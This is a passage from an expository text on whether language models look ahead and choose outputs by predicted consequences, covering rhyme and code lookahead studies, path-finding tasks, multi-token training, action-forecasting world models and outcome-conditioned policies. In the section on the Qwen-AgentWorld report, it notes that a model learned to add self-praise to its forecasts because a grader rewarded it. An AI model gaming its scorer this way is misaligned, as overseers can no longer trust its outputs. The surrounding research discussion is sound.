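### How common is it?

Nainani and colleagues turned the rhyme experiment into a general test for planning. A feature passes if it points to a later token, and if suppressing it early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. They call the behavior improvisation when a feature for the later token matters only just before that token appears.

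Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Claude, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where they combined with features for the rhyme sound and for compulsion, so the model rhymed without looking ahead.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B sometimes looked ahead when writing code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python exercises that the model solves. They classified it as planning in 13 and improvising in 11, and could not assign the other 36 to either group. One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which leaves room to specify what to sort by. A feature for the later "1" was already active at that point (Python counts from 0, so 1 means the second item). When the researchers suppressed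 this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

They then tested the base model, which solved all 11 improvising exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. This comparison favours the tuned model because it used only exercises that model was known to solve, so the base model could only tie or lose. The base model also had features that passed the test, though they sometimes pointed to the wrong token. For example, in an exercise on forming the largest number from a list of digits, they pointed to "max" where the tuned model's pointed to "sort". Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training improves existing lookahead but doesn't create it, which is consistent with the point that losses at later tokens already train earlier computation.

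One of their examples raises doubts about the test itself. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, the test traced the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the network's first layer at the word "find". That word seems to come from the opening instruction, "Write a function to find", before the prompt has mentioned tetrahedral numbers. A transformer's state at one word can't depend on later words, so nothing at "find" could be a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model write a worse program, but a feature can be necessary for a good answer without being about a particular later token. The researchers' main example of competing plans comes from the same exercise. The base model pointed both to the correct "2" and to a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it recovered the right formula when the researchers suppressed the minus sign. This is better evidence about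 how the two tendencies compete than about whether either was a plan.

Ma and Rui studied rhyme again in 14 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, and in each family the signal was stronger in the largest model than in small ones. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui swapped states between two runs, such as one whose first line ended in "fright" and another whose first line ended in "fear". If the model relies on its state at the line break, putting the "fear" state into the "fright" run should produce a second line that rhymes with "fear".

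| Model | Lines that switched rhyme after a swap at the line break | After a swap at the last word of the first line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

The other 11 models switched in at most 7 per cent of cases after a swap at the line break. Swapping in states from an unrelated sentence, or all zeros, had almost no effect at the last word, so the changes there weren't due to general disruption. Nearly all the models had information about the rhyme available at the line break but didn't use it, and relied on the first line when producing the rhyme. Each test used only five pairs of lines with 20 samples per pair, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large for the small sample to matter much.

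This shows that information a probe can read may do nothing in the network. The positive result for Gemma-3-27B is also weaker evidence of looking ahead than it seems. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions. These heads bring the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. The information they copy could be only that the next line has to rhyme with "fright", with no particular future word in it. Ma and Rui also measured only whether the second line ended in the new rhyme, not whether the words leading up to it changed. The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku remains the stronger evidence that a later word shapes earlier ones.

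These results are hard to generalise. Lookahead appears in some models and tasks but not in others that seem similar. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lacked the lookahead found in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Within a family of models, though, signs of lookahead tend to increase with size, so its absence from small models is weak evidence about much larger ones.

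### Keeping an unused path in reserve

Consequence-based selection requires a system to represent more than one option and compare where they lead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this with small transformers trained from scratch to find a path through a network of numbered nodes, from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. The question was whether, when a model correctly answered with one path, its state before answering also contained information about the other correct path.

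To find out, they compressed the model's internal states into a limited set of codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In short puzzles, the state before answering contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. In longer puzzles the ratio was 1.45. The model solved 92 per cent of the short puzzles and 60 per cent of the long ones, so the unused correct path stood out less from the decoy in the puzzles the model solved less often.

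They used the same method to measure how far ahead the model computed before it wrote anything. When they trained a model on sentences from an artificial grammar, in which nearby words largely determine each other, the information about later outputs fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the short path puzzles it didn't fall this way, and there was more information about the second step than about the first. We would expect this if the model worked backwards from the goal. How far a model looks ahead thus seems to depend on how much doing so helps with the task.

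A model must represent both paths to choose between them, but representing both doesn't show that it is weighing its options, because a passive predictor would also have to do so. If the training examples answer such puzzles sometimes with one correct path and sometimes with the other, the log loss is lowest when the network divides its probability between them, as with "mouse" and "ball". To do that, the network has to identify both paths and rule out the decoy, but it doesn't have to prefer either path.

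A test of consequence-based selection would have to make one path better than the other, for example by penalizing a later step in one of them, and check whether the model's first step changed. The penalty would serve the same purpose as spoiling the rats' food. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't test whether the model ranks the paths, and neither did the rhyme experiments or the programming exercises, so none of these results shows consequence-based selection. The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku does show a later token guiding an earlier one, and the programming exercises show this less certainly.

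### When the first step depends on the goal

Next-token training fails to produce any lookahead on some simple tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed one in which several paths lead out from a central node like the arms of a star. The input lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to know which arm ends at the goal. After that, each node has a single onward connection, so the model can find the next node by looking up the current one in the list. A young child could find the right arm by starting at the goal and tracing the line back.

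After training on 200,000 examples, the models reached perfect accuracy on the training puzzles but did no better than chance on new ones of the same shape, getting about a fifth right when the puzzles had five arms. This was true of transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and of Mamba, which has a different design.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing. During training the model always sees the true path so far, so it can get every node after the first by looking up which node follows the previous one. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave the trained models a randomly chosen first node. The models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

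The cheat also removes the signal that might have taught the model to look ahead. Losses at later positions train earlier computation only while the model still makes errors at those positions. Once the model can look up each later node, the loss there is close to zero, and only the first node still has a substantial loss. With five arms, a model that guesses the first node loses about 2.3 bits on every puzzle. To do better, it has to learn the whole chain of backward steps at once, because a mistake in any step leaves the answer no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the search then grows exponentially with the length of the path. For example, ten candidate operations for each of five steps would give 100,000 combinations.

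When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model wrote the path from the goal back to the centre, it learned the task easily because every step was now a lookup. They suspect that something similar happens with stories, where a writer has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict that it will resolve. A model could learn to write resolutions that fit what came before without learning to prepare for them. This conjecture would be hard to test.

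Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, showed that the log loss doesn't prevent a model from learning to look ahead. They kept ordinary next-token training but, in some examples, inserted a piece of the later path, between special markers, before the first node. The model then had to predict a later node without having seen the one before it, so the lookup didn't work. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent on stars with 2, 5 and 20 arms, from 50, 20 and 5 per cent respectively, even when the model wrote its answer in the normal order with nothing inserted.

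On paths twice as long, the model stayed at about chance, 50 per cent for two arms, when it wrote normally. It reached 91 per cent when it wrote out a piece of the later path before giving the answer. This is an unusually visible case of forecast-guided preparation, because the forecast is written out and the steps that follow depend on it. We can't tell from the accuracy whether the model compares the arms, because tracing the path back from the goal gives the right first step without considering any other.

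### Training on several tokens at once

If the problem is that training scores one token at a time, an obvious remedy is to train the model to predict several at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried an extreme version, in which the model had to produce the whole path while seeing only blanks in place of the true path. This worked on some of the easier star graphs, where the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as if tracing the path backwards. On most of the graphs, the task was so hard that the models couldn't even fit the training examples.

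Multi-token prediction, the more common method, keeps the next-token loss and adds losses for later tokens, all predicted from the same internal state. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their path-finding models with each method. On long paths, accuracy was 60 per cent with next-token training and 85 per cent with multi-token training. On short paths, it was 92 per cent with next-token training and 88 per cent with multi-token training. Across all their measurements, they found no consistent difference between the two.

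*LightMTP* uses larger models, with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measures the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Its planning task is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 2, 5 and 7 by adding 5 and 7 and then multiplying the result by 2. Starting with 2 plus 5 leaves two 7s, which cannot make 24.

The table compares next-token training with three existing designs and with one version of the paper's method, which predicts the network's later internal states instead of later tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a short story, and CORE is an average over 22 general benchmarks. The Countdown figures are for versions that look four tokens ahead.

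| Training objective | Countdown (%) | LAMBADA (%) | CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 46.4 | 43.6 | 40.4 |
| Meta's design, extra layer for each later token | 51.4 | 42.1 | 39.3 |
| Meta's design, without the extra layers | 55.8 | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek's design | 55.4 | 35.7 | 35.8 |
| *LightMTP*, single later state | 55.5 | 43.3 | 40.1 |

All the multi-token methods in the table helped with Countdown, and looking eight tokens ahead raised the best score to 58.9 per cent. The designs from Meta and DeepSeek did worse than next-token training on both general tests, although they trained on 12 to 21 per cent more text. They also predicted the next token less accurately on held-out web text. The LightMTP version in the table kept almost all of the general performance. Many of the smaller differences are within the variation between training runs, but the drop in performance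 with DeepSeek's design is substantial. Earlier work also found that predicting several tokens hurts models below about 3 billion parameters, so the drop may be smaller in larger models.

The paper also tracked whether the target could still be reached after each equation, and the multi-token models kept it within reach more often. They may have compared possible first equations by where they lead, or they may have learned from many solved puzzles to recognise a promising first equation at a glance. We can't tell which from scores on finished puzzles.

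## How well language models predict what an action would do

In Countdown, arithmetic determines the result of each equation, and nothing outside the text responds to the model. But much of what language models now write gets a response. A model working as a software agent may type a command into a terminal and get output back, or tap a button in an app and open a new page. Predicting that response is action-conditional prediction, and researchers can check the prediction by carrying out the action.

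They call the task next-observation prediction. The model receives a description of the environment, a record of every action so far with what the environment returned, and one new action. It has to write out what the environment will return next. With $c$ for the description, $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions, the network $f_\theta$ produces

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t}).$$

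*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at Alibaba, gives two examples. In one, an agent runs a Python script that expands a table into a much wider one, and the model should predict an out-of-memory error. To do so, it has to work out how big the new table will be. In the other, the agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page, and the model has to write the HTML of the checkout page.

### One network that acts and forecasts

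A log of a terminal session alternates between commands and output. A network that has learned next-token prediction on such logs can continue one from any point, producing a command if the log stops where the user would type and the computer's output if it stops just after a command. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) splits the probability of such a log in the same way as for the shop's message and the customer's reply. The factor for the action is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the factor for the observation is a forecast of the result. One network can learn both from one loss. If the log puts each result before the action that led to it, the network instead learns to infer the action from the result.

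"It only predicts text" is accurate about a language model's training loss but incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish a command the model writes from the output it predicts. Software sends the command to a computer, where it may delete a file, whereas a predicted output changes nothing. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "what text comes next?" with "what will happen after this action?". That contrast is too sharp for a terminal log, where the text after a command shows what happened when it ran.

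Someone who uses a model as an agent normally sees its policy, meaning the actions it chooses, but not its predictions of what those actions will do. The program around the network stops it at the end of a command, runs the command and puts the real output into the text, so the network never has to write down a forecast. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't directly train forecasting either, because it scores only the action tokens. Practice sessions already record what each action led to, so *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss that trains the model to predict the output tokens, while rewards continue to train the action tokens. The real output can't influence the choice of command, because it comes later in the text.

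Much of an environment's output isn't worth predicting, though, such as random product codes on a shopping page. Under the log loss, the correction to the true token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave that token. A code with a probability of 0.01 therefore produces a correction of 0.99, nearly the largest possible, although nobody could have predicted it. Lu and colleagues switched to a loss whose correction is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 in this case, so noise affects the network's training less.

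Zhu warns that a network can produce plausible sequences without accurately learning what actions do, and that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee good forecasts for unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Researchers therefore have to measure how good the forecasts are.

### Training on records of interaction

The Qwen team collected more than 10 million records of interactions with seven kinds of environment: terminals, software repositories, web search, tool servers, Android phones, web browsers and desktop operating systems. The model received phone, browser and desktop screens as text descriptions.

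Training had three stages. First, the model continued its pretraining on these records, with the usual next-token loss. The team left out most of the loss on replies that only repeated the request, so the model learned mainly from replies with new information. Second, it trained on examples that included reasoning about the result before the forecast, again with the next-token loss. Third, it trained with reinforcement learning, where another language model scored each forecast against the real observation and a program checked some of the answers.

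To test the result, the team built AgentWorldBench, which has 2,170 cases from sessions in which five strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, attempted established benchmark tasks. A separate model, GPT-5.2, compared each forecast with what the real environment had returned and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. File contents had to match exactly, but a process number only had to be plausible. Scores go up to 100, but they aren't the percentage of forecasts that were right.

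| Model | Average over seven environments | Terminal | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, smaller version | 47.7 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, after training on interaction | 56.4 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, larger version | 54.7 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| The same, after training on interaction | 58.7 | 57.7 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 35.1 |

Training on interaction helped both versions of Qwen3.5, and the smaller one gained more than twice as much. But without this training, GPT-5.4 came within half a point of the best model that had it, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that model on terminals. So the most capable general models can forecast the results of computer actions about as well as a model trained specifically to do so. These results don't show how much of this ability comes from pretraining alone, because GPT-5.4 and Claude had also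 been through post-training, very likely with a lot of practice at using tools.

Every model scored lowest on web search. A search engine's reply depends on the constantly changing web, and the query and history contain little information about what is on the web at that moment. The larger Qwen model's score on tool servers did not improve, going from 68.3 to 68.2.

In a further experiment, the team ran the reinforcement stage on terminal sessions only, then tested the model on other environments too. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminal sessions, 11.8 on web search, 11.5 on software repositories and 5.0 on tool servers. The team concludes that the model had learned something general about how environments respond to actions. That may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which we would also expect if the model had quickly learned what kind of answer scores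 well. The team saw a version of this during training, when the model began to comment in its forecasts on how successfully the operation had gone, because this raised its score. They countered it by checking some forecasts with a program and giving no credit for self-praise where the output had to match exactly.

### An audit with the wrong answers

Many researchers train agents to forecast observations because they expect better forecasts to lead to better actions. For example, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to forecast what would happen next in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent. The obvious explanation is that the model acted better because it could foresee more.

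Che and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the training and corrupting the answers. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, read a history and an action, reasoned, and wrote a forecast of the next observation. They trained three copies with different rewards:

- **True observation:** the reward measured how similar the forecast was to what really happened next.
- **Mismatched observation:** the reward measured how similar the forecast was to a real observation from some other point in the records.
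- **Coin flip:** the reward was random and had nothing to do with the forecast.

They then checked the models' forecasts on 1,200 new cases and had each model attempt every task 64 times. The results below are for ALFWorld when the game listed the permitted actions.

| Training | Forecasts correct (%) | Success on a single attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
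| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's forecasts much worse than no training at all, yet it solved almost as many tasks as the model trained on correct observations. So most of the improvement in acting can't have come from better forecasts. Correct observations did help somewhat on single attempts, where the model trained on them was 3 points ahead of the mismatched one and 7 points ahead of the coin-flip one.

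Training on true observations gave even worse results when the game didn't list the possible actions and the model had to come up with its own. The model trained this way solved 52.9 per cent of tasks within 64 attempts, against 70.8 per cent for the mismatched model and 74.1 per cent for the coin-flip model. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, training on true observations raised the share of correct forecasts from 36.7 to 71.7 per cent, but that model still solved fewer tasks within 64 attempts than the other two trained models.

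Training changed how the models reasoned. All the trained models considered alternative actions more often and spent less time repeating cycles of steps. These cycles took up 24.7 per cent of the untrained model's steps in the first setting but only 1.9 per cent of the coin-flip model's. It is much less clear why a random reward would have this effect. In one game, a model with mismatched training had to heat an apple. It wrongly reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, but tried it just in case and succeeded.

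Che and colleagues also compared models at 710 fixed decision points. The model trained on true observations gave odds of the real next observation over a wrong one that were roughly 10,000 times higher than the mismatched model's. After reasoning, however, the two models chose similar actions. In these experiments, the model could forecast what would follow an action, but its forecasts had little effect on which action it chose.

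This was one small model in simple text games, and there is evidence on the other side. Che and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and co-workers in which models that represented the state of a Rubik's cube more accurately gained more from later training. Lu and colleagues found that adding their forecasting loss to reinforcement learning raised ALFWorld success from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 77.6 to 80.6 per cent for one with 7 billion. The baseline training already rewarded success, so these gains are better evidence than a comparison with an untrained model. But the baseline had no second loss, and the audit suggests that the right baseline is one with a second loss on the wrong observations.

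A weak link between forecasting well and acting well isn't very surprising. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) points out that an agent often needs only the part of the next observation that bears on its next decision. For example, a model can improve its forecasts by predicting the wording of a room description more accurately, but this won't help it find an apple in the room.

### Video with and without the actions

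Text mixes actions with their results, so it is hard to tell how much a language model has learned from each. The two are easier to separate in video, because most video doesn't record the commands that produced the events it shows.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system from Meta that learned in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet, without any information about actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this family of models learns by predicting an internal summary of hidden regions of a video, instead of their pixels. After this stage, the system was good at recognising movements, with 77.3 per cent accuracy on a standard test. When it watched someone in a kitchen and predicted what they would do next, the right action was among its five best guesses about 40 per cent of the time.

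The researchers call this second ability "human action anticipation", but it is passive prediction, and the system couldn't have used it to control a robot. For example, if a camera shows a robot arm above a cup, the next image depends on whether the arm moves left, moves right or closes its gripper. A predictor that doesn't receive the command can only forecast what arms in that position usually do.

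The second stage added the robot's actions as an input. Using less than 62 hours of robot video, the researchers trained a further model to predict the next internal summary from the current one and the robot's action. Given an image of the goal, this version could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without rewards or training on those particular tasks.

The first stage therefore taught the model to represent scenes and how they tend to change, and the second taught it what the robot's own movements do. The second stage needed less than a ten-thousandth as much video as the first. This supports Patel's view that learning from observation is a useful place to start, and also fits Sutton's claim that observation isn't enough. The result applies only partly to language models, because a terminal log already contains the commands. A language model can therefore learn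 what actions do from the same kind of data it used in its first stage.

### One step at a time

AgentWorldBench and the audit both give the model the true history and ask it to predict a single observation. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) argue in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* that a model can do this perfectly and still be unfit to simulate a longer sequence, where it must continue from its own predictions.

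Their simplest example is a number that shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and then receives a random nudge with a variance of 1. The best forecast of the next value is 0.9 times the present one, and its average squared error is 1, which comes entirely from the nudge. Two steps ahead, the first nudge has shrunk but a second has joined it, so the error is $0.81 + 1 = 1.81$. In general, with shrinkage $a$ and nudges of variance $\sigma^2$, the error after $K$ steps is

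$$R_K = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{2K}}{1-a^2}.$$

In one experiment, the error was 0.998 at one step and 5.10 at sixteen. Teacher forcing hides this growth because it supplies the true value at every step, so the training loss stays at about 1 however long the sequence is.

The error grows because the future is uncertain, not because of a flaw in the model, so it would be a mistake to treat a single chain of best guesses as what will happen. A simulator that adds a random nudge of the right size at each step produces realistic sequences, and Wang and colleagues accept that, in this case, one-step training supplies everything needed to build one.

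The chain of best guesses can also be wrong on average. Suppose each number is the square of the previous one plus a random nudge with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the best guess for the next number is 0, and squaring that gives 0 as the guess for the number after it. But the true average two steps ahead is 1, because the first nudge is squared, so upward and downward nudges don't cancel.

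In another case, the present observation doesn't contain enough information. A point moves around a circle, and the network is given only its horizontal position, which doesn't show whether the point is on the upper or lower half. Eight steps ahead, a network given one position had an error of 2.27, compared with 0.03 for a network given the last eight positions. Both were trained only on one-step errors. Training the second network on eight-step sequences made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the longer history.

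These were small predictors that output a single point, and language models differ in ways that answer much of the objection. A language model gives a probability to every possible token and the sampler draws one, which restores the randomness at every step. It can also use a long history, and by the chain rule, if its next-token probabilities were exact, the probabilities of its simulated sessions would be exact too.

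The objection still matters because all models make mistakes. If a simulated terminal session has a 95 per cent chance of staying correct at each step, it has only a 44 per cent chance of still being correct after sixteen steps. After the first error, the model is also continuing a session that no real computer would have produced. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that errors accumulate when language models continue from their own forecasts. In the board game Diplomacy, a language model that didn't know the other players' moves also overestimated how well an agent's plans would work in the real game.

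Longer simulations can still be accurate enough to be useful. The Qwen team trained an agent entirely in sessions of up to 50 turns simulated by their larger model, and tested it on two benchmarks of everyday computer work. Its scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general Qwen model without the special training did the simulating, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. The comparison between simulators matters more than the gain itself, because the audit showed that an agent can improve for reasons unrelated to accurate forecasts. The agent had the same kind of training with both simulators, and the specially trained one helped more.

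### Actions missing from the records

As with rare remarks in the training text, a model's average score is weak evidence of how well it predicts the results of rare actions. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks whether the training data contain the combinations of situation and action that later decisions will depend on. The actions in AgentWorldBench came from strong agents, so few of them are pointless.

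Models seem prone to predicting that an action will succeed when it actually fails. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a household game in which a model predicted that an agent would pick up a soap bottle from a bin, but the game returned "Nothing happens." The model had generalized from records of similar actions that had worked. Video models make the same mistake. *MiraBench* (2026) reports that a model prompted to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton showed it lifting the carton cleanly, probably because most of the robots in its training videos had succeeded.

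Data preparation can make this worse. The Qwen team removed records of phone, browser and desktop sessions in which an action had changed nothing on the screen, because a slow network usually caused these cases and training on them would have taught the model to copy the previous screen. But some actions really do nothing, and a model trained this way has fewer chances to learn which ones.

Models predict the effects of actions better when their training data are more varied. *From Word to World* (2025) found that trained language models can simulate text environments reliably, but that their reliability depends heavily on how much of the possible behaviour the training covers. *pico-WAM* (2026) studied a small model that predicts outcomes and selects actions. It used a simulator to add the results of actions that the demonstrators hadn't chosen, and the model became better at ranking alternatives.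 In the Diplomacy study, language models misjudged the effects of orders that nobody had given. Models with further training on records of events did far better, provided they knew what the other players had done.

A model's confidence could help identify its bad forecasts. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a language model to predict the terminal output of machine-learning programs before they were run, and its more confident predictions matched the real output more often. But the soap bottle example suggests that a model can be wrong because an unfamiliar action looks familiar, and in such cases it may still be confident.

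### Its own action or a typical author's

A recorded command can also be evidence of what its author knew, like the expert's choice of box. Suppose an engineer's log contains a command to display the file "notes.txt". Engineers usually open files they know exist, so the best prediction is that the file's text comes next. If a language model working as an agent guesses the filename and types the same command, the likely output is an error saying the file doesn't exist. The network assigns the same probabilities in both cases unless something in the history shows who typed the command and what they knew.

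As with the boxes, the problem is smaller when the history includes the hidden facts, here the state of the machine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* supplies the starting state for many of its sessions and reports that simulation is worse when this description isn't detailed enough. A detailed description should also reduce the confusion between the model's commands and an expert's, though the paper discusses it in terms of accuracy.

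Another remedy is to train the model on the results of its own actions, as Lu and colleagues do. This made the forecasts in the padlock game less overconfident. *WMLLM* (2026) also uses the model's own actions. Before acting, the model predicts what its proposed solution will do, and the error in that prediction becomes part of the training signal.

Even a model that perfectly forecasts the results of its actions can't always work out what a different action would have done on the same occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this for models that learn from ordinary records of actions and results. Suppose a boat steers north and a current carries it 30 metres east of where the model expected. The model's forecast for a north-east heading averages over all the currents it has met, so it doesn't account for this particular one. The paper's remedy is to shift that forecast by the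 same 30 metres. This works if the current would have pushed the boat equally far on either heading, which can't be confirmed from the records.

AgentWorldBench can't show whether a model predicts what a command does or what usually follows when an expert issues it, because agents other than the model being tested chose the actions. A more informative test would hide part of the machine's state, let the model choose its own commands, and compare its forecasts with what the computer prints. If the model's errors were mainly expecting files that weren't there, it would still be predicting as if whoever wrote the command knew where to look.

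## Choosing an output by its predicted consequences

Che and colleagues found that a model can forecast what an action will do and still choose its actions on other grounds. To choose an output for its predicted consequences, a system needs:

1. several options,
2. a forecast of what each option would bring about,
3. a ranking of the forecast outcomes, and
4. a choice that would change if the forecasts or the ranking changed.

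The owner of the shop with the late parcels can meet all four. She could send an apology, which customers answer with thanks 90 per cent of the time, or an excuse, which earns thanks 30 per cent of the time. She prefers thanks to complaints, so she apologises. If she heard that this customer hates apologies, she would send the excuse. She would also send it if she wanted a complaint, perhaps to try out a new complaints form. If $U(r)$ is how much she values a reply $r$, she picks

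$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{r} P(r \mid h, do(a))\,U(r).$$

If thanks are worth 1 and a complaint 0, the apology scores 0.9 and the excuse 0.3. Another owner might always apologise because her mother taught her to. She would send the same email today, but she would still apologise after either change.

Sampling from a language model meets none of the four conditions by itself. A single token is rarely an option in the relevant sense, since "We" could begin either the apology or the excuse. Each token's probability reflects how often writers continue that way and is not a forecast of what the token would bring about. The sampler draws a token according to these probabilities without comparing anything.

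Always taking the most probable token looks more like choosing because it ranks the tokens, but it ranks them by how usual they are. A program that always sent the most probable message would apologise even to a customer who hates apologies, if shops usually apologise. The network might compare outcomes internally, but neither way of picking tokens requires it to.

### Asking for what winners did

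Developers can make a predictor favour successful actions without any explicit comparison of actions. They put a label for the result at the start of each record, train a model on the records, and then begin a new record with the label for success. The model continues with the kind of action that tends to appear in successful records. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, works this way, and a user does something similar by starting a prompt with "Here is a reply that delighted the customer".

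By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for an action becomes

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)}{P(\text{success})}.$$

For the late parcels, the probability of an apology rises from 0.60 to $0.54/0.66$, or about 0.82. This is close to choosing by consequences, because each action's success rate now affects how likely the model is to take it.

One remaining fault is that the formula contains $P(a)$, the action's usual frequency. Suppose one shop in a hundred offers an immediate refund, which always earns thanks, and the others send a message that earns thanks half the time. The probability of a refund given thanks is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.495)$, or about 2 per cent, but an owner who cared only about being thanked would offer the refund every time.

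The other fault is that $P(\text{success} \mid a)$ is the success rate of the people in the records, and the model may go on to act differently from them. Douglas and colleagues show the effect with a three-card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win the prize. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever the later cards are. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

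Suppose that a model learns from players who choose every card at random, and that there are 800 of them:

| First card | Players | What happens to them | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 400 | 100 play two more diamonds and win, 300 play a heart and lose | 100 |
| Heart | 400 | Half win, whatever they play next | 200 |

Of the 300 winners, 100 opened with a diamond, so a model that predicts these players perfectly gives

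$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

Conditioning on a win has made the model less likely than a random player to open with a diamond, the opening that can guarantee the prize. Random players who open with a diamond usually go on to lose, so that opening is less common among winners, although the model would not make their later mistakes. When the model does open with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who opened that way followed with two more diamonds. It wins half of the games that it opens with a heart, so it wins two thirds overall. A database of beginners' chess games would mislead in the same way about a sharp opening that beginners mishandle, even for someone who knew the right moves.

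Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. In the game with the prize and the frog, the model drew a false conclusion about where the prize was, while here the hidden fact is how the player will continue. A larger model or more records of random players wouldn't help, since the model already predicts those players perfectly.

### Retraining on its own games

The remedy Douglas and colleagues propose is to let the conditioned model play, keep the games it wins, train on those, and repeat. If $\pi$ is the present policy, one round replaces it with

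$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = P_\pi(a \mid s, \text{win}),$$

the probability of each action in situation $s$ among the policy's own winning games.

The first round gives the 1/3 above. From then on, the records contain only a player who always follows a diamond with two more, so the success rate after a diamond is 1 instead of 1/4. The second round gives

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12} = \frac12,$$

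and the same calculation gives the later rounds:

| Policy | Probability of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| After round 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After round 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After round 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After round 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After round 5 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The odds of a diamond double every round because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart. A diamond never becomes certain, but after ten rounds the odds are 256 to 1.

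Retraining also gradually corrects the other fault. For a game with a single move, Douglas and colleagues show that after $k$ rounds the probability of an action is proportional to $P(a)\,P(\text{win} \mid a)^k$, where $P(a)$ is the action's original frequency and $P(\text{win} \mid a)$ is its success rate. The success rate therefore matters more with each round, and in the refund example the refund becomes the more likely message in round seven. They prove that the process converges to an optimal policy for any game with finitely many situations, actions and moves and a win-or-lose result at the end, provided that the starting policy gives every action some chance. An action that never appears in the records keeps a probability of zero however often the model is retrained.

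They tried two rounds of this on tic-tac-toe, after training a small model on all 255,168 possible games. The opponent moved at random, and a win counted 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. When the model moved first and started from the label for a win, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. It also rose from 0.62 to 0.68 when the model moved second, although the retraining games didn't include that case. Their measure of incoherence, the gap between the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions given a win, did not shrink steadily, but they had proved only that it shrinks in the long run.

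The retrained card player makes the right choice nearly every time. But if the organisers changed the rules so that three diamonds lost, it would keep opening with a diamond until further training changed this.

### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

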